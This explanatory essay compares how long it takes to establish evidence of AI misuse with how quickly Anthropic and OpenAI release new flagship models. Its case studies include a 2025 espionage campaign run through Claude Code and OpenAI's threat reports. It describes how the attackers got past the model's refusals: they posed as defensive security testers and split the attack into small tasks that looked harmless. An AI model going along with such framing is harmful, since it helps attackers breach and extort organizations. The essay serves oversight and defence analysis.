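# Why evidence of AI misuse often arrives after the next model is released

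## How quickly models are replaced and how slowly misuse is established

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies develop these models, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models. Most people use them for ordinary work such as writing software or analyzing documents, but some use them to break into computer networks, run frauds or spread propaganda. Misuse evidence means findings about how real people used, or tried to use, a released model to do harm.

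Evidence of misuse takes time to collect, and developers release new models in the meantime. The evidence lag is the time from a model's release until someone can use findings about its misuse. The release interval is the time between the release of a model and that of its successor, a later model from the same developer that replaces or outperforms it. If the lag is longer than the interval, the developer has to choose the successor's safeguards (the filters, access rules, monitoring and account bans that limit misuse) before those findings are available. How often this happens depends on both quantities, and only the release interval is easy to look up.

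### What testing before release can show

Developers test a model before release and describe the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. Governments test models too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on those tests. The institute's methods include automatically graded question sets, long written tasks, simulated environments in which a model acts step by step, attempts by experts to defeat safeguards, and studies that compare people with and without AI help.

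Such tests measure ability well. Among models released up to October 2025, the institute found that the best completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Non-experts writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one if they used frontier models rather than the internet alone. The tests also measure how hard safeguards are to get past. For certain malicious requests, the effort experts needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart, though they got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

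A developer therefore knows at release that its safeguards probably have weaknesses, but not which ones people will find, how many people will look, or whether the model's help will make a difference against a real target. UK AISI cautions that its evaluations do not capture every factor in real-world impact. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature, because what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts, the tools and the other systems around it. It adds that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

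Scaffolds are outside software that lets a model search, run code or split a job into parts, and programmers write much of this software after the model comes out. According to UK AISI, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with minimal scaffolding in late 2024, when the gap was widest. A model in its fourth month of use can therefore be more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it, and only observing real use will reveal that.

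### From release to publication

A misuse case has several stages: the model's release, first misuse, detection, investigation, bans, changes to safeguards and publication. They don't always happen in this order (a developer may ban an account the same day it is noticed and investigate afterwards), but each stage has its own causes of delay.

A new model may be misused within hours of its release if someone who already abuses the previous model switches to it. More ambitious schemes start later because their operators first need to get accounts, perhaps under false names, learn what the model refuses, and build the software that turns its answers into an attack. Investigators usually reconstruct the date of first misuse afterwards, so the first case they find may not be the first that occurred.

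Detection is slow because harmful requests resemble legitimate ones. A security consultant and a thief may both ask a model to look for weaknesses in a server, and a careful thief will divide the job into pieces that each look harmless. Developers use classifiers, automated filters that detect harmful requests or answers and may block them, but because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier flags may be harmless. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Out of ten million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so someone has to review about a hundred flags for each harmful request they find.

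The developer may also be unable to see who is sending requests, because many people use a model through another company's product, which connects to the model through the developer's programming interface (API). In June 2026 OpenAI added a dashboard that shows blocked requests by end user, according to its *Changelog*, but the dashboard relies on identifiers that the other company attaches to its requests. In other cases a victim or a security firm reports the misuse, and the lag then includes the time the victim took to notice it.

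Investigators start with a suspicious account and have to establish what its owner was doing, which other accounts belong to the same operation, and whether the activity had any effect outside the developer's systems. The developer can see the requests and answers on its own systems but not the victim's network, so it may need the victim's cooperation to learn whether an attack succeeded. Records can also expire. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a 30-day data retention requirement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two Claude models from September 2026, with exceptions only by express authorization. If a developer deletes ordinary records after 30 days and notices an operation 60 days after it started, the earliest exchanges may be gone unless a filter saved them at the time.

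Bans are technically quick, and delays in issuing them are partly deliberate. Closing one account warns the operator, who can open others. Waiting a week may let investigators map the whole group, but the misuse continues during that week. Changes to safeguards take longer because engineers need examples of the new method, then have to adjust a classifier to recognize it and check that the adjusted version does not block thousands of legitimate users. A developer can put a separate classifier in front of several models at once, but changing how a model itself responds generally means more training and may wait for the next version.

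Before publication, which is the last step, the developer may need to warn victims, give the police time to act, have lawyers read the text, and remove details that would help imitators. Developers also tend to gather cases into a threat report, a published account of misuse they have found and disrupted. OpenAI does this periodically, and Anthropic did it for Claude in September 2026. If reports come out at regular intervals and cases finish at random times, a finished case waits half an interval on average, so a report every 90 days adds about 45 days.

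### The developer's lag and the public's

A developer can act on a finding long before publishing it, so every case has two evidence lags. The developer's lag ends when its staff know enough to change something, and the public's lag ends at publication, when other developers, customers, researchers and governments can use the finding too. A threat report published in September may describe accounts that the developer closed in spring, so the developer may already have known about the misuse when it released its summer models.

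A developer can respond within days when it needs only an aggregate signal. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI did not have to identify an offender or reconstruct a scheme first. But a rise in flags does not show its cause, so it gives safeguard designers much less to work with than a completed investigation.

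If a developer has found misuse of one model but releases its successor before publishing the finding, outsiders cannot check whether the successor's safeguards address that misuse. They have to take the developer's word until the finding is published, and by then a newer model may have replaced the successor.

### How often Anthropic and OpenAI release new models

The table below shows both companies' flagships from August 2025 to early December 2026. A flagship here is the most capable general-purpose model a company had offered to the public at the time.

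Most of the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, but two are inferred from its *Model deprecations*, which lists when the company will withdraw its models. The earliest possible retirement date for each recent model is exactly one year after its launch. The date for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027, which implies a launch on November 9, 2026. An earlier version of the list implies in the same way that Claude Opus 4.1 launched on August 5, 2025. The dates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's own notes, and the date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026), which reported the release on the day it happened. The remaining OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software products stay in service. That site lists GPT-5.5 as released on April 23, 2026, a day before OpenAI opened it to developers, but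 either date gives the same median.

| Anthropic flagship | Released | Days since previous | OpenAI flagship | Released | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | – | GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | 111 | GPT-5.1 | Nov 12, 2025 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 84 |
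| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9, 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | 84 | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 69 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | 75 |
| **Median interval** | | **70** | **Median interval** | | **75** |

Each company released eight flagships in about fifteen months, with a median interval of 70 days at Anthropic and 75 at OpenAI. (Access to Fable 5 was interrupted from June 12 to July 1, 2026, which GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes to US export controls.)

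Some of the table's omissions are debatable. It leaves out Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic presented as cheaper models close to or level with its Fable line, and the Mythos models, which only selected organizations could use. It also leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-tier model released in September 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Counting those last two as flagships would give medians of about 63 days for Anthropic and 56 for OpenAI.

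Counting minor variants changes the interval between releases much more. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell smaller, cheaper or more specialized versions of their models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding restricted models and those made for images, sound or video, these variants add eight release dates for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI. They reduce the median interval to 24 days at Anthropic and 22 at OpenAI, counting models released on the same day once. GovAI, a research organization, counted more broadly and found 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or roughly one every eight days across the four companies.

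Counting only some releases gives longer intervals. OpenAI's column has only one change of whole number, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which took 392 days. In Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line, the four models from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 came out at intervals of 141, 133 and 90 days. The Sonnet intervals are relevant to a fraudster who uses a mid-priced model and will move to the next one. The flagship count seems the most useful for judging whether a developer must set safeguards for new abilities before it has findings about the old ones. Counting every variant exaggerates the problem, since a small model released weeks after a large one may do little that the large one could not.

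### How many successors are out when the evidence arrives

If a developer releases a new model every R days, and evidence that one model was misused arrives L days after its release, the developer has by then released L/R successors, rounded down.

Suppose a model is first misused 30 days after its release. The developer takes another 60 days to detect the misuse and 30 to investigate it, and publication takes 60 more. The public then learns of the case 180 days after the model's release. By then, the developer will be releasing the model's second successor if it releases a model every 90 days, or the third if it releases one every 60 days.

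The developer's lag in this example is 120 days, because its staff have their findings before the 60 days of publication begin. By then, the developer has released one successor if it releases models every 90 days, or two if it releases them every 60 days. Faster publication would help outsiders a good deal, but it would not by itself give the developer its findings before the next release. At Anthropic's median interval of 70 days, the developer would have 40 days after the first misuse for detection and investigation, which take 90 days in the example. It would also have to settle the next model's safeguards some time before launch. If it did so two weeks ahead, it would have 26 days.

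Releases are irregular, so the formula should be checked against actual release dates. Ten of the flagships in the table were at least 180 days old on December 5, 2026. By its 180th day, Claude Opus 4.1 had one flagship successor. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 each had three, and the other five each had two. If evidence of misuse had taken six months to arrive, at least one newer flagship would already have been out in every case, and usually two or three. Even Anthropic's Risk Reports, which reassess catastrophic risk across its models every three to six months, are far enough apart for one or two new flagships to come out between them at the median pace.

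The 180-day lag is an assumption, and the result depends on it. A 60-day lag would be shorter than the typical interval between flagship releases at both companies, while a one-year lag would leave the public's evidence of misuse about five flagship models behind.

Careful experiments on people can take longer than investigations of misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, some with AI models of mid-2025 and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how many completed a set of tasks modeling the production of a virus (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without). The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Active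 Site's own summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, nonetheless reports a positive trend in the group with AI, so the result does not settle what newer models would do.

### Why late evidence keeps some value

A model usually stays in use after its successor is released. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic still offered Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 to developers, although it had since released several stronger models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, will have been available for 424 days when its availability ends on January 22, 2027. According to the dates on endoflife.date, GPT-5 will have been available for 491 days when OpenAI shuts it down in the API on December 11, 2026. If a finding about either model had appeared 180 days after its release, the model would have remained available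 for months afterward.

AI companies remove old models from their chat products sooner than from their APIs, which let people connect models to their own software. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, 119 days after its release, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.5 lasted 174 days there, according to notices collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, and Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from the model menu in its Claude app after 164 days. Evidence with a lag of 180 days would have come too late for all three models in the chat products, but all three were still running in the API.

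An older model can also remain part of a newer one's defenses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics in Fable 5's place. Knowledge of how to misuse Opus 4.8 therefore still applied when people used Fable 5.

Once a model is retired, findings about it are no longer directly useful to most customers and are harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies. When the company retired Opus 4.1 from its API in August 2026, it let researchers apply to keep using the model.

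## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs software with little supervision, to break into companies and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It described the operation as the first documented large-scale cyberattack in which an AI system did most of the work. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after finding the operation but before publishing the report, and released its next flagship, Claude Opus 4.5, eleven days after publication.

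### What the attackers did

The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four. Anthropic told the newspaper that the group had not breached the US government, but would not say whether it had targeted any part of that government. Anthropic did not name any victims.

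The operators chose a target and entered it into software they had built, which handed out the work to many copies of Claude. To get past the model's refusals, they posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Claude looked for weaknesses, helped break in, sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and wrote up the results. It mostly used freely available security tools. People approved the main steps, such as going from surveying a network to attacking it. They also had to check Claude's output, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

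### How Anthropic measured the model's share

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace, number and pattern of the requests in its own records. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone can type. Far more data also went into the model than text came out, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. (In a web summary with the same title as the report, Anthropic at first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, and corrected it the next day.)

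This is good evidence that software was sending most of the requests, but weaker evidence for a figure as specific as 80 to 90 percent, because Anthropic did not publish the calculation or define a unit of work. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed between 1 and 14 percent of the working time in those examples. The human share would be much larger if measured by important decisions, since people made all four to six critical decisions that Anthropic counted in a typical attack.

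The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the software around Claude was the hardest part and that people did it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the attacks themselves would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. That comparison is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it is also Anthropic's own estimate.

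### The dates, and the model

Anthropic's report gives the date of detection only as mid-September 2025. In December, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). That activity therefore began around the start of September at the earliest.

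An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations, contacted the authorities and, according to Graham, set up detection for similar behavior. The table counts days from September 15, so figures that depend on the detection date could be off by a few days.

| Date | Event | Days from detection |
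|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4.1 | −41 |
| Early September at the earliest | First confirmed offensive activity | −14 or later |
| Mid-September | Detection | 0 |
| To about September 25 | Investigation, bans, notification of victims | 0 to 10 |
| September 29 | Release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 |
| November 13 | Publication | 59 |
| November 24 | Release of Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 |
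| December 17 | Graham's testimony | 93 |

Neither the report nor Graham's testimony identifies which version of Claude the attackers used. They cannot have started with Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic detected the campaign about two weeks before releasing that model. Opus 4.1 was the most capable Claude model generally available at the time, but the attackers could also have used Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, both released on May 22, 2025.

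The evidence lag depends on which model the attackers used. If they used Opus 4.1, Anthropic had its main findings about 51 days after the model's release, and the public had them after 100 days. If they used one of the May models, the lags were about 126 and 175 days. Without knowing the version, outsiders also can't tell which model's safeguards failed or compare them with the next model's.

Sonnet 4.5 had been on sale for 45 days when the report came out. Opus 4.5, the next flagship, followed eleven days later, so if we count only flagships, the public received this evidence before the successor. That was probably too little time for anyone outside Anthropic to influence how the company trained or protected Opus 4.5, but customers and researchers could at least ask about the campaign when the model arrived.

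### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

Less than three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a similar case, in which a criminal, GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to expose it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have hit at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher. Claude worked on the break-ins, analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. A person directed this operation much more closely than in the espionage campaign, which is why Anthropic later called the espionage an escalation.

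The dates are less certain here. Anthropic published the report on August 27, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025), but did not include a detection date. Its November report dated the findings to June, while Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* places the campaign in July. Both could be right if Anthropic first noticed the criminal in June and the attacks continued, but no source confirms this.

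If the June date is correct, the public learned of the misuse 58 to 87 days after Anthropic identified it, about as long as it later waited for the espionage report. Opus 4.1 came out during that wait, 22 days before the public could read about the extortion. Anthropic did not name the model in this case either.

The company responded much as it had in September. It banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners, and began building a classifier for this kind of activity along with a second detection method. It did not date these steps, but the classifier was still unfinished at publication.

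GTG-1002 started attacking within about three weeks of the August report, and possibly within days. It used the same product, and its operators also claimed to be security testers. The summer's countermeasures did not prevent the next serious case, though they may have shortened it. Graham said that Anthropic's detection systems included classifiers for cyberattacks, but did not say whether the classifier begun that summer was one of them or which system caught the group.

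### What outsiders could not check

Security researchers criticized the November report within a day, mostly for its lack of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other organizations can search their systems for them to find out whether the same group has attacked them. CyberScoop quoted Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that the report had no indicators and that existing security products already detect the tools it describes. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant with the same complaint. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

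Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers part of Beaumont's objection, since some defenders had indicators to search for. But the limited sharing does not help a hospital or small manufacturer without an agreement, or let outside researchers verify the account.

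Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted much more detail. She pointed out that readers could not tell which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools, or how often people had to step in. Graham partly answered her in his testimony a month later, acknowledging that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques and saying that its speed and scale had changed. He did not provide the examples of prompts, code and failures that Easterly had said defenders needed.

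The attribution to China was also hard to assess at first. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* noted that Anthropic had not explained the attribution. Klein and Graham later cited the group's network infrastructure, its choice of targets and its working hours, which followed the Chinese working day and holidays. China's Foreign Ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

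Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that a state group would choose a large American model, where it was likely to be caught, over a private one. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. If she is right, the two weeks Anthropic took to detect them are a poor guide to how long a group trying to hide would go undetected.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hacking methods, has since added an entry for the case. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, sorts the attackers' actions into standard categories, which makes the case easier for defenders to use. But it closely follows Anthropic's description and doesn't independently confirm it. Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence about what Claude did, and because the company did not name the victims, outsiders could not ask them what they had seen.

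### Whether late publication matters if the developer acts early

One could argue that only publication was delayed in this case, and that the evidence reached the people who could act on it in time. Anthropic had banned the accounts and warned victims by about September 25, several days before it released Sonnet 4.5. It didn't need a public report to do so, and publishing sooner might have helped other attackers copy the method.

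This is largely right about Anthropic's own immediate response. The company took at most two weeks to detect the campaign and ten days to investigate it, far less than the 90 days assumed for those two stages in the earlier example. It also had some new detection in place when those ten days ended, which may have helped protect Sonnet 4.5 as soon as it was released.

The timing of the slower changes is less clear. By November 13 Anthropic had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, but it did not say when. Graham placed this work "during and after the campaign", so some of it could have come after Sonnet 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5's training was almost certainly over before the investigation ended, so any change that required more training could only have been made in a later version. Anthropic was also still building prototypes of a system for detecting autonomous attacks early. In December,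 after Opus 4.5 had come out, Graham still described that system as a prototype.

The argument is much weaker when applied to other developers. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and it expected attackers to misuse competing models in similar ways. To find out whether GTG-1002 or anyone else was doing so, another developer had to search its own records for the same pattern of many accounts, small tasks and a claim to be testing security. Graham said that Anthropic took steps to share indicators with other leading AI companies with which it has agreements, but he gave no date. Developers without an agreement had nothing to search for until November 13, and then only a general description. (Anthropic predicted in November that the techniques would spread, and its next threat report, from September 2026, covers operations that it disrupted from December 2025 onward.)

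How much the delay hurt defenders depends partly on whether Beaumont is right. If their existing products already recognized the tools, an earlier report would not have helped them spot an intrusion, but it could still have given them a reason to fix weaknesses sooner. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a finding that organizations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. About 49 days passed between the end of Anthropic's investigation and publication. An organization that learned in late September how fast such attacks could move might have fixed some of its weaknesses by November, although a general warning would not have told it which ones to fix first.

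Outside assessors were in the worst position because, unless Anthropic told them privately, they did not know about the campaign. Any customer, researcher or regulator who evaluated Sonnet 4.5 at its release would have wanted to know that a group had just talked the previous models into espionage, and to test whether the same story worked on the new one. After publication, Vineeta Sangaraju of the security company Black Duck asked in The Record which pre-release tests show that a model will reliably keep to its safeguards. By then Sonnet 4.5 had been in use for more than six weeks.

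Governments knew some of this earlier because Anthropic had contacted the authorities in September, but not everyone responsible for oversight necessarily knew. The House Committee on Homeland Security's request for Anthropic's testimony, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), is dated November 26, thirteen days after Anthropic published its report and two days after the release of Opus 4.5. At the hearing, Representative Dale Strong asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see when attackers misuse AI tools. Graham replied that he wasn't familiar with what they could see.

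## OpenAI's periodic threat reports

Anthropic gave the espionage campaign its own report, whereas OpenAI's threat reports usually cover several cases. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI began the series in February 2024 and was the first AI lab to publish such reports. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Some ran scams, wrote malware or planned surveillance, and others ran influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion or politics.

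OpenAI usually describes who the users seem to be, what they did, what they asked the model for and what effect they had. It describes methods in detail but seldom gives the date of a ban, and it usually calls the model "ChatGPT" or "our model". Readers have to work out how old the evidence is from other dates in the text.

### How often the reports appear

OpenAI published two more reports in 2024, on May 30 and in October. The table lists reports from 2025 and 2026 and the flagship models OpenAI released between them.

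| Published | Contents | Days since previous | New flagships since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 21, 2025 | Eight case studies | – | – |
| Jun 5, 2025 | Ten case studies | 104 | GPT-4.5, o3 |
| Oct 2025 | Seven case studies | 123–148 | GPT-5 |
| Feb 25, 2026 | Seven case studies | 117–142 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |
| Jun 10, 2026 | Two Chinese influence operations | 105 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| By Aug 6, 2026 | A scam network in Cambodia | 57 at most | GPT-5.6 Sol |
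| Aug 25, 2026 | A Russian influence operation | 19 or more | None |
| Oct 8, 2026 | A Russian and an Iranian influence operation | 44 | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI dated the October 2025 report only by month, but the report links to an article from October 6, so it came out on that day or later. The June 2025 date comes from Connecticut Public (2025), which covered the report on June 5. The August 6 date is when TechRadar published *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, so OpenAI may have published that case slightly earlier. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had separate lines of chat models and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). GPT-4.5 and o3 led those two lines in spring 2025, so the table counts both.

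The list may be incomplete. OpenAI also published an account of a coordinated attempt to extract its models' reasoning for training other models, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news article from November 8.

OpenAI released at least one flagship model in all but one of the gaps between reports. A case that just missed one report therefore usually became public after OpenAI had released another flagship. The gaps became shorter in summer 2026, when OpenAI began to publish cases one or two at a time, which should reduce how long a finished case waits for publication.

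### Three cases and their dates

In November 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation aimed at Ghana's presidential election. This is one of the few bans that OpenAI dated, though only to the month. The operators ran a website for a supposed youth organization and used OpenAI's models mostly to write comments on their own social media posts, which made the posts look popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) made the case public between 83 and 112 days after the ban. In the meantime, OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model.

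OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), gives no ban date for one case but gives better dates for the activity. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

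OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and memes online. They recorded view counts as of November 28, so they knew of the campaign by then, about six weeks after the user first asked for help. OpenAI published the case on February 25, 2026, 89 days after the date of the view counts and about 133 days after the first request. GPT-5 was the flagship at the time of that request. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 by November 28 and GPT-5.2 by publication, and it released GPT-5.4 eight days after publication. If the user had GPT-5, the public's evidence lag was 202 days.

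The dates in OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, are much less precise. Iranian operators had used ChatGPT to improve articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 published articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI released seven flagship models between those dates. The articles do not show when the operators started using ChatGPT, and some may have appeared after OpenAI closed the accounts. The misuse could therefore have lasted more than a year or much less.

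One event in the Russian operation from the same disclosure has a clearer date. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). GPT-5.5 was the flagship model that month, and it had two successors by the time OpenAI published the case.

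### Why the missing model version matters

OpenAI wrote only that "our model" refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi. It named no version of its own models in its reports of June 10 and August 25, 2026, and neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny gives one for the October cases. In a case from February 2025, Chinese users debugged code with help from OpenAI's models for a tool meant to monitor protests in the West. OpenAI identified the Meta model named in that code by version and size, as llama3.1:8b, but called its own models "our models".

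Without the model version, readers cannot tell whether a finding concerns the current model, one that OpenAI has already replaced, or several. If the model that refused in the Takaichi case was GPT-5, its refusal does not show whether GPT-5.2, the flagship at the time of publication, would also have refused. In the Iranian case, the operators may have stayed with one old model, or they may have moved to each new flagship as it came out, with no version's safeguards stopping them. The second possibility would be far more worrying for anyone assessing the next release.

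OpenAI presumably has the version in its records, so the omission affects outsiders much more than its staff. In its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said that its safety teams use what they learn from such cases to improve detection and the models' behavior.

There are reasons to leave the model version out. Naming it could tell attackers which model is easiest to fool, although this matters less once the model is retired. A long-running operation may also have used several versions. For influence operations, the version often makes little difference, because even older models can translate an article or write a short comment.

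In one case from the February 2026 report, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts, so the size of the audience probably depended on the accounts rather than the model.

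In hacking, a stronger model may find a weakness or complete an attack that an older one could not, so the missing model version matters more in the October 2025 malware cases. In one case, Russian-speaking criminals asked for pieces of code that looked harmless separately and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. GPT-5 had come out two to three months before the report. If the criminals had used only older models, their results would be weak evidence of what they could have built with GPT-5.

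Findings about people and methods stay useful for longer than findings about a model. OpenAI connected the user in the Takaichi case to a known Chinese influence operation partly through a website it had first exposed in May 2024. Banned users also try to come back. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a marketing company in the Philippines that was flooding social media with political comments and apparently tried several times to regain access after OpenAI banned it. Investigators who know how such a group behaves can look for it again whichever model it uses next.

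### The conclusion that attackers add AI to existing methods

Since early in the series, OpenAI has reached much the same conclusion, that attackers add AI to methods they already use. In May 2024, it reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the influence operations it had stopped. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, who works on the reports, as saying the operators still used human writing alongside AI, "mixing the two". In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to their existing workflows rather than designing new ones around it. It repeated the point in February 2026, and in August it called AI "a supporting tool" in a Russian campaign. It wrote that the October 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making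 some of the work easier.

Each time OpenAI published, much of the evidence probably came from models that were no longer its newest. GPT-4o had been out for 17 days when OpenAI published its May 2024 report, so nearly all of that report's evidence must have come from earlier models. The October 2025 report could have covered at most the first 85 days of GPT-5's use. In the February 2026 report, the activity in the Takaichi case and in a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader took place mainly in October and early November 2025, before GPT-5.1 was released. OpenAI made its October 2026 disclosure 35 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra and 40 days before replacing that model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

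The conclusion about influence operations has nevertheless held for more than two years and through many flagship releases, so it probably does not depend on the model. The methods did become more automated. In June 2025, OpenAI described fraudulent job applicants who had moved from writing false résumés by hand with AI to generating some of them automatically. In the February 2026 report, a Cambodian romance scam used an AI chatbot to greet and flirt with its targets, then passed them on to human staff who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. These are substantial changes in how the work is done, even though romance scams and false résumés are both older than AI.

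The reported impact has also varied. OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread. It put the two Chinese operations of June 2026 in Category 1 and the Russian operation of October 2026 in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The higher rating is weak evidence that AI made influence operations more effective, because the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content.

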